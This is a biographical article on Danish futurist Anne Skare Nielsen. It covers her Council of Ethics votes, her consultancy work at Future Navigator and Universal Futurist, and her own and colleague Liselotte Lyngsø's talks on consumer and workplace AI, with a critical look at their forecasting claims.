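# Anne Skare Nielsen, Danish futurist and co-founder of Future Navigator

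## Education and the Danish Council of Ethics

Anne Skare Nielsen (born 1971) is a Danish futurist, lecturer and author. She trained in biology and political science, sat on the Danish Council of Ethics in the mid-2000s, and was a partner in the Copenhagen consultancy Future Navigator from 2003 to 2019. She has since worked under the name Universal Futurist. Much of the information about her career comes from promotional biographies. The council's reports are better evidence because they are dated and list her by name beside particular opinions.

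### What a futurist does

A futurist studies possible futures and advises people on them for a living. The Danish word is *fremtidsforsker*, literally "future researcher", which sounds more academic than the job often is. Futurists look for early signs of change, judge which will spread (trendspotting), and help companies or public bodies decide how to respond, usually through reports, workshops and lectures. Their discipline, futures studies, covers possible, probable and preferred futures. Work on preferred futures involves little prediction, because the futurist asks what a client wants and works back to what would have to happen first.

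Scenarios differ from forecasts, though outsiders often confuse the two. Suppose a seed company is wondering about the Danish market. A forecast might be that there is a 30 per cent chance that Danish farmers will grow genetically modified maize commercially within ten years, and anyone can check it when the ten years are up. A scenario writer would instead describe, say, two Danish markets ten years on, one where shoppers have stopped caring about the label and one where supermarkets refuse to stock the crop. The company then asks whether its plan would work in both. The exercise can be useful even if neither market comes about, which also makes it hard to show afterwards that it was done poorly.

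Nielsen's own publicity combines predicting the future with envisioning a preferred one. In *Anne Skare Nielsen*, a biography written to sell her services, Future Navigator ranked her among "the world's elite" in visionary leadership, which it defined as the ability to "predict the future and transform it to a vision". It also promised to help clients "zoom in on your preferred future". The biography contains little information about her actual method.

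### Education and early work

Nielsen took a bachelor's degree in biology and then a master's in political science, both at the University of Copenhagen. The council's 2006 membership lists provide some support for the master's outside her publicity, since they put *cand.scient.pol.*, the Danish title for that degree, after her name. They do not mention biology, but they give most members only one title.

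The Future Navigator biography names no employer before 2003, going straight from her two degrees to the partnership. It lists ethics as one of her specialities but does not mention the council.

### The council and its wider remit

The Danish Council of Ethics (Det Etiske Råd) advises parliament, ministers and public authorities, and is also supposed to encourage public debate. According to its *About us* page, it has no legislative, executive or judicial functions. Nobody can instruct it, and its members decide which requests to take up. The minister of health is free to ignore its advice.

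Parliament created the council in 1987, when reproductive medicine was advancing faster than the law. *Etik i tiden* (Kappel and Lykkeskov, 2007), the council's twentieth-anniversary book, collects several accounts of its founding. In one, the former minister Ester Larsen recalls that fertility doctors had begun offering test-tube fertilisation to childless couples without asking anyone. The council therefore dealt with the health service and biomedical research on human beings for its first seventeen years.

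The Danish Council of Ethics took on plants and food through an administrative reorganisation. In the notes to Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om Det Etiske Råd* (2004), the bill for a new Act, the government complained that advisory bodies on biotechnology had multiplied and risked duplicating each other's work. It wanted a single council for the ethics of biotechnology and gene technology wherever these affected people, nature, the environment or food. Animals stayed with a separate Animal Ethics Council.

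Parliament then added two philosophical statements that were not in the government's bill. The first is that respect for human dignity extends to the first phases of life, including fertilised eggs, and the second is that respect for nature rests on the premise that nature and the environment have value in themselves. The Act, which Kappel and Lykkeskov reprinted in full, took effect on 1 January 2005. The statement about nature is relevant to the council's first big task in its new field, which was a question about usefulness to human beings.

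The council has seventeen members. A parliamentary committee picks nine, none of whom may hold a seat in parliament or in local government. The minister of health picks four, and the ministers for the environment, food, science and business pick one each. The council must include both lay people and professionals, and neither sex may outnumber the other by more than one. Members serve three years and can serve a second term. In 2006 Nielsen's colleagues included a bishop, a pastor, several professors, a journalist and a graphic designer.

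### When she was a member

Nielsen was a member of the council by 22 June 2006, when it adopted a report on DNA registers, and was still a member that September. She had left by the start of 2008. Ministeriet for Sundhed og Forebyggelse's *Medlemmer af Det Etiske Råd pr. 1. januar 2008* (2008), the health ministry's official list, names seventeen members, and the only Nielsen is Elsebeth Gerner Nielsen, a rector. A press release of 15 January from Ministeriet for Sundhed og Forebyggelse (2008) names the same seventeen members.

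Her exact dates are less certain. She may have served a single term from 2005 to the end of 2007, but this is a guess based on five people on the 2008 list who had joined on 1 January 2005, the day the new Act took effect, and were starting a second term. Members did not all start together, since the bishop, Elisabeth Dons Christensen, joined in April 2006. It is also unclear who chose Nielsen, because the council did not mark each member's nominator on its lists from 2006, as the ministry did on the 2008 list.

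Det Etiske Råd's *Etiske aspekter ved nye typer af stamceller og befrugtningsteknikker* (2010), a report on new kinds of stem cells and fertilisation techniques, came out almost three years after Nielsen left the council, so none of its opinions are hers.

### Genetically modified plants, 2006

In the autumn of 2005 the environment minister, Connie Hedegaard, asked the council for a statement on usefulness (*nytte*) in gene technology. She was less interested in risk assessment than in usefulness, ethics and faith, intangible matters that were important in public debate. The council responded with *Nytte, etik og tro i forbindelse med udsætning af genmodificerede planter* (2006), which discusses these three matters in relation to the release of genetically modified plants. Nielsen sat in the nine-member working group that prepared it, but two people in the secretariat wrote the text, so she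 may not have written any of it herself.

The subject had been contentious in Denmark for a decade. In December 1996 activists met the freighter *Hanjin Tampa* at Aarhus, where it arrived carrying soybeans, a few per cent of them modified to tolerate the weedkiller Roundup. Denmark and four other countries later refused new marketing permits until the European Union tightened its rules. The Union did so, but in a 2006 survey 51 per cent of Danes still said they would avoid, or probably avoid, food with a GM label.

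The European rules were based on risk to health and the environment and, according to the Folketing bill notes, did not require authorities to consider ethics in individual decisions. The council wanted to know whether the state should also consider how useful a plant was, which would have been a new kind of test.

Its members agreed on a restrictive reading of the precautionary principle, since a modified plant that spreads may do irreversible damage, but they would not rule out controlled releases in advance. They thought society should ideally judge each plant as a whole and give ethical considerations great weight. They also agreed that a plant's usefulness is hard to predict. Low-fat chips from a modified potato might make people thinner, or might lead them to eat more chips. Cassava with less cyanide might improve health in poor countries, but not if farmers there could not get the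 seed.

The fifteen members split on the narrower question of state approval, and the council printed their names under each position. The foreword to Kappel and Lykkeskov's book helps explain this practice. In it, the council's chairman, Ole J. Hartling, wrote that the council does not solve ethical problems and that anyone who expected it to give the right answer would be disappointed. Its tradition was to publish conflicting views with the arguments for each.

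Ten members held that the approval procedure should consider a plant's usefulness. Four of them, including Hartling, required that a plant pose minimal risk and also do substantial good, either by meeting a fundamental human need or by relieving a serious environmental problem that nothing else can relieve. They started from the integrity of nature, which some based on religion and others on the wisdom built up over millions of years of evolution. The other six thought that a clear expected benefit could outweigh some risk, and that a plant with minimal risk needed no benefit.

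Nielsen belonged to the second camp, with the philosopher Klemens Kappel, Niels Jørgen Langkilde and Anne-Marie Skov. The four thought usefulness should play no direct part in approval. In their view, the authorities should refuse a plant if they can show grounds for thinking it endangers people or the environment, and otherwise anyone should be free to grow and sell it. According to Det Etiske Råd, they reasoned that judgements of usefulness are too elastic and subjective to be left to politicians or officials, and that consumers should make them through what they choose to buy. They also believed that thorough risk assessment could reduce the dangers to an acceptable level, or at least to one not very different from that of chemicals.

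Only the journalist Klavs Birkholm took the third position. He thought usefulness was highly relevant, but meaningless unless the authorities also considered who gains power over farming when patented crops spread. He wanted them to be extremely reluctant about modified rice or maize for food, and more open to plants that don't affect the structure of agriculture, such as one designed to detect landmines.

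Nielsen's group would have approved a plant with negligible risk and no evident use, while Hartling's would have rejected it. But the rule Nielsen signed up to was stricter on risky plants than the position of the six members who would trade risk against benefit. Elsewhere the council discussed a highly nutritious plant that carries a real risk, which a country with widespread malnutrition might reasonably accept and a well-fed one reject. Under Nielsen's rule, the risk should keep the plant out of both countries, because benefits cannot count in its favour. How strict this is in practice depends on how much risk the authorities would treat as disqualifying, and the four members who supported the rule did not give a threshold.

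Their rule is also in some tension with the shared call for an assessment of the whole. The council dealt with this by treating that call as a broad ideal and the numbered positions as answers about one official procedure. This is coherent, but it leaves open who would carry out the broader assessment if the state looks only at risk and shoppers decide the rest. The four also did not appeal to nature's value in itself, the premise that parliament had just written into the council's founding Act. A risk test protects nature from damage, but it does not address the objection that altering a species is wrong even when no damage follows.

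The council at first considered presenting its recommendations as scenarios, but rejected the idea because it found the field too complex for meaningful pictures of the future. It is not clear from the published account who suggested scenarios or whether Nielsen argued for them. A futurist could well have objected that complexity is a reason to write scenarios, since a simple field would allow a forecast. The decision still looks defensible to sceptics and enthusiasts alike, because Hedegaard had asked what role usefulness *ought* to play, and imagined futures cannot answer that question.

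### A DNA register of all citizens, 2006

Two months before it finished its work on plants, the council adopted *Et DNA-profil-register, som omfatter alle borgere i Danmark?* (2006), on whether the police should keep DNA profiles of everyone in the country. A profile is a row of numbers giving the lengths of certain stretches of DNA that do not code for inherited traits. It identifies a person without directly revealing such things as a disposition to illness. Danish police had kept a register since 2000. In 2005 parliament opened it to anyone charged with an offence that can bring eighteen months in prison, and dropped the rule that the police should normally delete an acquitted person's profile after ten years.

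No member of the council would accept compulsory testing of people with no connection to crime. Three members, including Kappel and Skov, still favoured a national register, though they conceded that it could not cover everybody without compulsion. Eleven members, including Nielsen, opposed the register.

Her reasons are not on record. Det Etiske Råd listed six opposing arguments and stated that each opponent relied on "one or more" of them. Some concerned privacy, possible misuse and the danger that one register would lead to further intrusions. The more practical ones were that nobody had shown that the benefits would justify either the intrusion or the cost. Nielsen had not been in the working group this time, and she is not named among the members who wanted to cut back the existing register, those who wanted to extend it, or those who objected to storing the biological samples.

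She did not vote with a fixed bloc in the two reports, since Kappel and Skov sided with her on plants and against her on DNA. Both of her positions may reflect a reluctance to let the state decide too much, in one case about what is useful and in the other about whose DNA to keep. This interpretation rests on only two votes, and her motive for the second is unknown.

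## Future Navigator, 2003 to 2019

Nielsen was a partner in Future Navigator for sixteen years and served on the Danish Council of Ethics early in that period. The firm sold talks, workshops and training to companies and public bodies. Its other leading figure was Liselotte Lyngsø, who is still there.

### Lyngsø and the founding

Lyngsø, born in 1970, had worked in futures studies for years before the firm existed. She took a master's degree in economics and politics at Oxford. According to her current Future Navigator biography, she then worked in the European Commission's Forward Studies Unit in Brussels, directed research at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, and worked in IKEA's scenario unit in Malmö. An older biography, Transition World's *Liselotte Lyngsø*, states that she spent eight years at the institute. She also ran Fahrenheit 212, an "ideas company" that belonged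 to the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi.

Nielsen had seen futures work from inside a public administration and a large company before she began selling it to clients of both kinds. Her old job may have helped win IKEA as a client. Future Navigator's *Happy Clients* lists four parts of IKEA, including its Canadian business and its Vietnam office, and Nielsen counted some "secret stuff" for the company among her favourite projects.

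Published accounts differ on who founded Future Navigator. Lyngsø's current biography says she founded the firm in 2003 and mentions no partner. The firm's own history page gives the year but names no founder. *Speaker, Anne Skare* (2020), a conference brochure, calls Nielsen a co-founder of Future Navigator and Universal Futurist. An undated speaker page from the Women Economic Forum calls her the "owner" of Future Navigator and also a partner.

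All of these are publicity texts, which speakers usually supply themselves. The most useful clue is that Lyngsø (2020), in slides for a client, used the title "founding partner", which makes most sense if there was another partner at the start. While the two women worked together, the firm also gave them the same title, "Futurist, Partner", on their workshop web pages. Nielsen was therefore probably a co-founder, and Lyngsø's biography may leave out a partner who has since become a competitor. The company's 2003 registration papers would show who owned it at the beginning, but none of the biographies cites them.

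Her departure from Future Navigator is easier to date and is usually given as 2019. Nielsen and Henrik Good Hovgaard founded Universal Futurist on 16 August 2019, according to companydata.dk's *Owners, management and financials* (2026), which draws on the Danish business register. That date is consistent with her leaving in 2019 but does not establish the month.

### What clients bought

Future Navigator's simplest product was a talk. In 2015 Nielsen spoke to a meeting of oil and gas companies that used software from the engineering supplier Aveva, and Future Navigator later posted her slides as *Aveva World Nordic Oil & Gas* (2015). Clients who wanted more could book a workshop or an "interactive keynote", in which the audience contributed. The firm also offered scenario workshops, but the jobs it documented for Nielsen were mostly talks and trendspotting exercises.

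For those exercises, Future Navigator made trend cards, each describing one change that might matter to the client, and an app called Trend Navigator for sorting them. Participants in a "crash course" that Nielsen gave to the United Nations' network of businesses could download their own set from Future Navigator's web page for the course, *UN Global Compact*. She led a similar workshop where participants spotted the trends themselves, with slides from February 2016 that described the future as "something we create together" (Future Navigator, 2016).

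Future Navigator also sold courses in its methods to people who would then need the firm less. Its *Master the art of trendspotting* advertised a course for those who wanted to host their own workshops, and recommended it as "cheaper than hiring a consultant". Another course taught customers how to earn money as speakers. In *What are Future Studies*, the firm explained this approach by comparing itself to a driving instructor, whom students no longer ask for directions once they have passed the test.

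Future Navigator's client list ran to nearly sixty names, among them the BBC, Danske Bank, Novo Nordisk, Vestas, the University of Copenhagen and the Danish foreign ministry. The list has no dates and does not show which clients booked a single talk and which hired the firm for longer work. In a testimonial, Birger Svenning Jensen, a manager at Nordic Waterproofing, credited the firm with helping his company go from unranked to fifteenth place in a ranking of good workplaces within a year, but he did not describe the help. An unsigned comment praising Nielsen for showing "both the old ways of thinking and the new rules of the game" appears word for word under two different events, in Future Navigator's *The New Rules of The Game* and on a page for a keynote from Future Navigator (2016), so it is unclear which event the comment was about.

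### The DONG conference, 2016

The job the firm documented most fully was a leadership conference in autumn 2016 for DONG, the Danish energy company now called Ørsted. Nielsen was the futurist in charge. Future Navigator's *DONG / DCS Leadership Conference* (2016) contains the instructions.

Nielsen began by giving the managers homework. Each had to name one trend that would be the big "GameChanger" for the energy sector and another that would change their own job as leaders in it. Each answer consisted of a picture, a short description and a title that "captures the movement from x to y". They had until 28 October to email their answers to Nielsen, and the firm did the layout.

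She gave them two examples. "From grey to green" was set 20 years in the future, when engineers had solved the problems of batteries' price and environmental impact, so customers could store electricity and use it when it was cheapest. In "From national to international", DONG's staff had become much more international, and some no longer lived in Denmark and had to be managed remotely.

Future Navigator made two sets of trend cards, one on energy and one on leadership. The managers downloaded an app in November and used it to map the trends on the bus to the conference in Sweden. Slides that Lyngsø used with another client suggest that such mapping involved asking how, what, why and when, with the labels "slow", "fast" and "game-changer" under "when". At the conference, the managers were to work together on "the ultimate keynote of our future", which Nielsen would then tell them as a story.

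The format was standard. Future Navigator sent out nearly the same instructions for another client, with a question about consumers and a deadline of 10 January 2017. It invited trends that were merely "annoying" as well as those that would change the game.

There is a good case for working this way. People who run an energy company know more about energy than a visiting futurist does, and some of what they know never reaches a strategy paper. Asking everyone in advance also gives quieter managers a chance to contribute before the loudest person on the bus speaks. Managers may also take more interest in a talk based on their own ideas.

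The same design has drawbacks. If most of the managers had read the same newspapers, they would have sent in the same trends, and the exercise included no step for checking them against data. Titles in the form "from x to y" also suit changes that run in one direction but are awkward for trends that might stall or reverse, which an energy company planning twenty years ahead would want to hear about. The firm published the assignment and the cards but no account of what DONG did differently afterwards, so the day's value to the company is unknown.

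### Technology and the new rules

By 2014, Nielsen's Future Navigator biography listed "street smart IT" seventh among her eight specialities, below leadership, mindset, ethics and education. The entry covered monitoring, big data, predictive analysis and "meaning mining and all that jazz".

Nielsen's work with DONG was very different from predictive analysis. A predictive analyst uses records of, say, electricity use to forecast a number, and can compare it with next month's meter readings. The trend cards began with hunches and ended in a story. Nielsen could have used both methods, since data might show which of the managers' trends had already begun, but the DONG instructions don't include a step for using data this way.

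Technology was also part of the firm's broader message, which it called the new rules of the game. Future Navigator compared business under the old rules to Monopoly, where one player's gain is another's loss, and business under the new rules to a computer game that people play to learn and everybody can win. The fullest version of this message is on a page under Lyngsø's name, *Game-Changers to the Patient Journey*, which contrasts "scarcity" with "abundance" and a cake that disappears with one that grows. Parts of the text address employees of the bank Nordea, although the workshop was about patients, so the firm evidently reused material from another job.

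The same passage forecasts that jobs in analysis, accounting and retail "have a 98% probability of disappearing". The firm gave no source or date, and it did not explain whether it meant every job in those fields or only certain tasks. Without a date, nobody can show the forecast to be wrong. It also seems to conflict with the promise of a game without losers, because accountants would lose their profession. The firm could reply that new work will replace the old, but it would need to explain who gets the new jobs and how soon, which the page does not do.

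### The book and the broadcasts

Nielsen's one known book is *En linedans fra idé til succes* ("A Tightrope Walk from Idea to Success"), which appears from its title to be about innovation. She presumably wrote it with Lyngsø, who includes it in a list of her own solo and co-written books. The biographies give neither a year nor a publisher. Transition World runs the Danish title together with a garbled English one, as if they were the same work, but Lyngsø's current biography lists *Don't Be a Bore – Explore* separately. If that is a separate book, Nielsen's part in it is unclear. Nielsen's own 2014 biography mentions no books.

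In 2015 and 2016 Nielsen presented *NewScience*, a magazine programme on the Danish news channel TV 2 News. mitCFU, a lending service for schools, catalogued several episodes for pupils from the sixth grade upwards and described the programme as covering science and technology that affect Danes' everyday lives.

mitCFU's *NewScience (21.10.2015)* (2015) opened with about fourteen minutes on Odense, which had become a centre for robotics. It then covered Danish doctors who use short electric pulses to push calcium into cancer cells until the cells die of exhaustion, and a Danish researcher's nanowires for very strong materials, with an item between them on the film *Back to the Future*, whose sequel sends its hero to 21 October 2015.

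A week later, the programme covered vacuum-dried vegetables that shops would have thrown away, YouTube's new paid service, the tunnelling for the Copenhagen metro, and traffic rules for drones, according to mitCFU's *NewScience (28.10.2015)* (2015). Around the time of the Paris climate conference, it concentrated on energy. mitCFU's *NewScience (25.11.2015)* (2015) records long reports on solar heating and offshore wind, and *NewScience (02.12.2015)* (2015) describes a studio discussion with a professor from the Technical University of Denmark about how to store wind power.

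Most of this was rather hopeful science journalism about things that already existed. The robots of Odense appeared as a way for Denmark to resist job losses, in contrast to the 98 per cent figure on Lyngsø's page. Both could be true, since a country might gain factory work from robots while losing accounting jobs to software, but a viewer who later attended one of the firm's workshops could have been confused.

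The firm's media clients included DR, the Danish public broadcaster. Nielsen listed "Constructive journalism – DR News" first among her favourite projects. Constructive journalism covers both problems and possible responses to them, and its advocates think that constant coverage of conflict and disaster gives audiences a false picture of the world. In a testimonial the firm selected for publication, Ulrik Haagerup, who was head of news at DR, wrote that its work "fuelled the idea of Constructive Journalism" and had inspired a fundamental change in how his newsroom worked. He did not credit Future Navigator with inventing the idea or say what Nielsen personally contributed.

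The firm's official ambition was to win the Nobel Peace Prize by transforming journalism, politics and education. Nielsen's 2014 biography presented this as Future Navigator's vision, but by the 2020 brochure it had become her own.

The brochure describes her as often active in the media. The Women Economic Forum called her one of Scandinavia's leading futurists and mentions both radio and television. Neither names a particular interview or article.

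### Whether futurists can predict

Future Navigator openly offered prediction. Nielsen's biography offered it in the first line about her skills. The firm also wrote in *Alectia Leadership*, a page for a workshop that a colleague led, that a futurist mind can "predict it, anticipate it, and – not least, create it".

Many other futurists would not make that offer. In Pictet's interview *Tamira Snell*, Snell, who is also a Copenhagen futurist, called the crystal ball a complete misunderstanding of her work and said that "we cannot predict what will happen". Lyngsø once directed research at the Copenhagen Institute, which publishes the magazine Farsight. Farsight's *The Prediction Problem* reports that most futurists prefer to explore several scenarios and that some consider prediction impossible, though it asks whether they are right.

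Danish futurists wanted to change society as well as study it long before Nielsen's time. Skov Andersen (2022) describes how Arne Sørensen, one of the pioneers, came home from the United States in the 1960s admiring the American faith in progress. He hoped to use futures research to bring American social science to Denmark and reform the country. Future Navigator's customers were more often banks than governments, but its talk of creating the future belongs to this tradition.

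Part of the disagreement is about the word "prediction". In her instructions to the DONG managers, Nielsen compared prediction to a surfer spotting the next big wave. A surfer sees a wave that has already formed, judges that it will reach her, and starts paddling. Prediction in this sense is little more than trendspotting, and Snell might not object to it. But the comparison only works for the near future. Nielsen's battery example was set in 2036, and nobody in 2016 could see a wave that would arrive then.

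The instructions also included the sentence "The future does not yet exist, so you cannot answer incorrectly." Taken literally, this would rule out prediction of any kind, because a prediction can be right only if it could also be wrong. As encouragement to shy managers it is sensible, and brainstorming often starts with such a rule.

Future Navigator's *Hvordan bliver man fremtidsforsker?* ("How does one become a futurist?") says that everyone has it in them to become one, by training their "future muscles" and turning trends into new perspectives that create direction and value. The training never ends, it says, but those who persist will *at times* see something before everyone else. That is a much more cautious promise than the one in Nielsen's biography, which placed her among the world's elite. The two could both be true, since anyone might learn a skill that few master. But to rank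 futurists by their ability to predict, somebody would have to write down their predictions and count how many came true, and the firm described no such scoring.

Future Navigator's *What are Future Studies* responded to people who ask about evidence by arguing that futures studies is "both art and science". It is an art because it needs imagination and intuition, and a science because futurists work systematically with research, statistics and data. The paper compared futurists to people looking for a cure for cancer, who also study something that does not yet exist. It added that Columbus would probably never have sailed if he had first needed an evidence-based analysis of his chances.

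The cancer comparison is partly fair, since a search can be scientific without having found a cure. But cancer researchers test candidate treatments on patients, and most of the treatments fail. The firm itself described scientists as people who collect data and then let other scientists go through it all systematically, but the DONG exercise included no such review.

Columbus is a worse example than the firm seems to have realised. He did forecast the distance to Asia, and his critics were right that his estimate was far too short. He survived because an unexpected continent was in the way. His voyage can support an argument for exploring, since bold ventures sometimes succeed for reasons nobody foresaw, but it gives a client no reason to trust the explorer's predictions.

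A record of successful forecasts would be a better defence, but the firm had little evidence of one. Future Navigator recalled that the word globalisation was still so unfamiliar in 2000 that futurists had to spell it out. But the firm did not open until 2003, and protests against globalisation had already shut down much of central Seattle during a world trade meeting in 1999.

Nielsen herself attached dates to few of her statements. The battery example has a 2036 deadline, but she wrote it to show managers what an answer should look like, and she did not say how cheap or clean a battery must be for engineers to have "cracked" the problem. Her other example for DONG barely counts as a prediction, since large companies already managed staff abroad in 2016. *NewScience* told viewers in November 2015 that green energy could technically make fossil fuels superfluous by 2050, but that political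 will was another matter, so continued oil use in 2050 would not prove it wrong.

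## Universal Futurist and artificial intelligence since 2019

Nielsen set up Universal Futurist with Henrik Good Hovgaard, a former schoolteacher with a master's degree in digital design who had run workshops about the future since 2005. According to companydata.dk, they founded the company in August 2019, each took half the shares through a holding company, and both became directors. Its address is in Dragør, outside Copenhagen.

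Universal Futurist's registered purpose is to bring futures studies to the world, which includes developing and testing techniques, training new futurists, and helping clients turn trends into products and solutions that benefit people and the planet. The company's official category is research and development in the social sciences and humanities. The founders' public output consists largely of slides for talks, so "research" here probably means developing new exercises and trying them on audiences.

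The company is small. Its revenue reached 7.5 million kroner in 2022, then fell every year to 5.0 million (roughly 675,000 euros) in 2025, while its staff grew from three to four. Annual profit halved over the same period, to about 870,000 kroner. The reason for the fall isn't clear from the published figures. Revenue may have been unusually high in 2022 because companies were holding conferences they had put off during the pandemic. Revenue in 2025 was still higher than in 2021.

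Future Navigator's *Do you want to be able to trendspot and design the future?*, an undated profile of Hovgaard, contains the fullest account of his aims for Universal Futurist. He hopes to spread its techniques around the world and build a global community of "future trainers". His speciality, future training, means working out which skills people will need and practising them immediately. He also encourages clients to drop "boring reports and visionless powerpoints". Oddly, the profile is on a competitor's website, perhaps because he and Nielsen were already using the name before they left, or because nobody took the page down.

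Nielsen's own publicity barely changed with the move. The 2020 brochure *Speaker, Anne Skare* called her both a tornado that lifts people up and the calm eye of the storm, an image Future Navigator had used in 2014. It also included one of her favourite sayings, "Smart has plans, stupid has stories", which is consistent with her plan to end DONG's leadership conference with a story.

### Advice for social housing

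Big data was one of Nielsen's specialities in 2014, but her known remarks on artificial intelligence all come from a 2024 talk at a conference of BL, the federation of Danish social housing organisations. Danish social housing is non-profit, and tenants help run it through elected boards, so many in her audience were used to managing things together.

In *Hvad siger fremtiden?* ("What Does the Future Say?"), Nielsen advised them to meet the world with an open mind, wake the "empathetic rebel", and help write new rules of the game so that everyone can win.

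Nielsen suggested a technique for keeping an open mind: when something irritates you, you say "interesting" or *nådada*, a Danish exclamation somewhere between "well, well" and "ooh", and look for the message in the irritation. She added that irritating people are usually right. She applied this openness to some uncomfortable ideas, such as that people may have to work until they die, though she imagined a "pause society" with breaks along the way. She also expected more health care to take place locally and an enormous demand for repairs and crafts.

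Her rebel is allowed to "feel a little criminal". One example was a "garden gangsta", presumably someone who grows things without permission. The empathy matters because, in a proverb she quoted, it takes a village to raise a child, but a child who feels left out will burn the village down to feel its warmth. She also asked which came first, the car or the driving licence. The car did, and the state wrote the rules once people were already driving. This could lead naturally into a discussion of regulating AI, but nothing in the slides connects the two.

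Nielsen spent only a few slides on AI in the lead-up to her third piece of advice, among others about local energy, sharing, and the idea that access to things is a form of wealth. She then moved on to heat, floods and refugees, and showed a map of the Earth after all the ice has melted and the sea has risen 67.5 metres.

### The free refrigerator

Nielsen wrote that "AI becomes your best friend," using the plural form of "your" to address the whole audience. Her examples are about groceries, though the phrase might suggest a chatbot for lonely people.

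In Nielsen's first scenario, the refrigerator could be free, and the food comes by subscription. The machine monitors the household's health, preferences and food waste. It also works with rubbish sorting, in a future where everything carries a deposit like the one Danes already pay on bottles and cans. Good behaviour earns rewards such as eggs, kitchen roll or the loan of a car. Her example was a fridge from the Chinese manufacturer Haier, but she did not say which of these things it could do. She said the fridge *could* become free, but stated without qualification that AI *becomes* a friend and the food *comes* by subscription.

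The slides may omit drawbacks that Nielsen discussed aloud, so the gains and losses for a household have to be worked out from the idea itself.

A family would save the price of the fridge and some trips to the shop. If the software is good, the family would also throw away less food, and someone with diabetes might get useful warnings. But the supplier has to recover the cost of the fridge, most likely through the price of the food. If a fridge costs 6,000 kroner and lasts ten years, the saving is 50 kroner a month. A family that spends 5,000 kroner a month on food loses that saving once the subscription is one per cent more expensive than the shops.

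Whether the arrangement cuts waste depends on how the supplier charges. With a flat monthly fee, the supplier saves money when less food is thrown away, but also when it sends cheaper food. If it charges by the item, it earns money even on food that goes uneaten, such as a forgotten bag of salad.

The household also gives up information. A record of what people eat and throw away can suggest that someone is pregnant, drinking heavily or fasting for Ramadan. A tenant might accept the fridge company knowing this, but not the landlord. A landlord could easily be involved, since a housing organisation is an obvious customer for several hundred free refrigerators.

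The rewards also depend on somebody defining good behaviour and the machine measuring it correctly. A tenant who misses out on free eggs loses very little, but one who can't borrow the car because a neighbour put pizza boxes in the wrong bin has a real grievance and needs a person to complain to.

The effect on choice is harder to weigh. When she was on the Council of Ethics in 2006, Nielsen wanted consumers to judge the usefulness of modified crops through what they bought. A subscription that picks their food gives them fewer chances to do that, although many people would gladly stop having to decide what to eat.

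Her third piece of advice could answer some of this, because tenants who help write the rules could decide what the machine records, who sees it, and whether a family that cancels can keep the fridge. Without such rules, someone seems likely to lose out.

### Recipes and shopping agents

Nielsen's second example was an AI that monitors food prices and creates recipes, and she cited a service called the Inflation Cookbook. Such a program needs much less information about the household than the free fridge does, because it can work from shop prices alone unless someone has an allergy. It is also easier to trust, because it helps the buyer find bargains, whereas the company behind the free fridge is selling the food.

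She paired it with a forecast that purchasing associations, in which people buy together, would undergo a "revolutionary" renewal. She wrote that associations have a lot of unused power and will use it together in future. AI fits her theme best here. Knowing the price of cabbage can help one household decide what to cook, and it can also help a thousand tenants negotiate a discount with a wholesaler.

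The recipe example was shared company material. Hovgaard's undated slides about food, *Hvordan gearer vi vores forretning til fremtiden* ("How Do We Gear Our Business for the Future"), contain the same sentence word for word, along with the same technique for irritation and a very similar line about organised consumers. He discussed AI a little more than Nielsen did, listing thirteen systems and what they do, from Siri, a personal assistant, and Gordon, which makes coffee, to ChatGPT, which answers questions. The list also includes Ross, a legal research tool whose maker had closed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He also described an AI that helps people judge whether food is still good to eat.

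By the end of 2026, AI could do some people's shopping without a special fridge. In July 2025, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent for paying subscribers. It could browse shops' websites and put together an order, and it asked the user before buying anything. This is fairly close to Nielsen's helpful friend, but the business model is different. The user pays for the software and can use any refrigerator and any shop, while in her example the food seller provides the refrigerator for free. She did not say when that would happen.

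No statements by Nielsen on AI safety, alignment or governance have been found, nor any on AI at all from 2025 or 2026. She may have made some in talks or interviews that are hard to find, so the lack of statements is not evidence of her views.

### Lyngsø on AI

Lyngsø has published far more on the subject than Nielsen, and she speaks only for herself. Her views are also easier to find because Future Navigator keeps a blog about her talks and interviews, written mostly in the voice of an enthusiastic colleague.

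One of Lyngsø's two most popular talks is "Super Intelligence – Unlocking the Human Potential". AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Lyngsø seems to use it more loosely, since she also covers war, demographics and sustainability and promises advice on "re-humanization" and "feedback fitness". The sales text on Future Navigator's page about her reads "You can win, but you can also lose. Everything." This is blunter than anything in the slides of Nielsen, who had told the housing organisations that everybody could win.

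The talk covers how to get the best out of your "digital twin" and whether you need an "AI bodyguard". Engineers use "digital twin" for a computer model of a real object, such as a turbine, that they keep up to date with measurements, but Lyngsø evidently means a twin of a person. Future Navigator's *The Future of Work with AI* and the posts alongside it help explain both ideas. One describes a personal AI clone that would do the dull tasks while its owner does something creative. The bodyguard would give its user real-time warnings, encouragement, security and advice.

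The bodyguard comes from a post about a report by the technology company TCS, which had consulted Lyngsø and other experts. Nine in ten people surveyed felt positive about generative AI, and the same share expected entry-level jobs to change significantly. One in ten thought such jobs might vanish, a milder outlook than the 98 per cent on Lyngsø's older page about accountants and shop workers. Sixty per cent said the company should own an AI coworker, and forty per cent preferred that employees bring their own.

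That disagreement matters for Lyngsø's idea. In another post she described personal assistants that listen to how people work, analyse their behaviour and suggest improvements for them and their team. If the employee owns such an assistant, it might warn her that she is taking on too much. If the employer owns it, her manager could use the same recordings to find out that she works more slowly after lunch, which would make the assistant closer to a supervisor than a bodyguard. The post presents the assistants as companions and does not discuss who can see what they record.

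Lyngsø's trends for 2025, written up for the magazine Woman, also included "Everyone gets a butler", an AI that plans meetings, health and holidays and saves its owner time. A related trend was that AI would move "from dialogue to action". The direction was right, as ChatGPT agent came out in the middle of that year, but "everyone" was too optimistic because OpenAI launched it only for paying users.

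Her talk at Datacenter Forum in 2024 was mostly about productivity. She said that AI had become as necessary as Wi-Fi and that it made young workers 43 per cent more efficient and experienced ones 17 per cent. Future Navigator gave no source. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested consultants with and without GPT-4, reports the same percentages as gains in task scores, with 43 per cent for consultants who had scored below average beforehand and 17 per cent for those above it. If that was her source, she described weaker performers as young and better work as faster work. Her other examples were anecdotes, including one from a representative at a Danish trade union, who said that training which once took two and a half years now took four to five months.

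She was most interested in what people might do with the time they save. In one of her examples, a social worker talks with a child about life at home while an AI in the background makes sure that she asks the right questions. Lyngsø argues that the adult can then listen properly instead of filling in forms. The hope is reasonable because paperwork does take attention away from children. But this use of AI is also among the riskiest she mentions, because a system that misses a sign of violence could do serious harm, and a child may speak less freely when an AI is monitoring the conversation.

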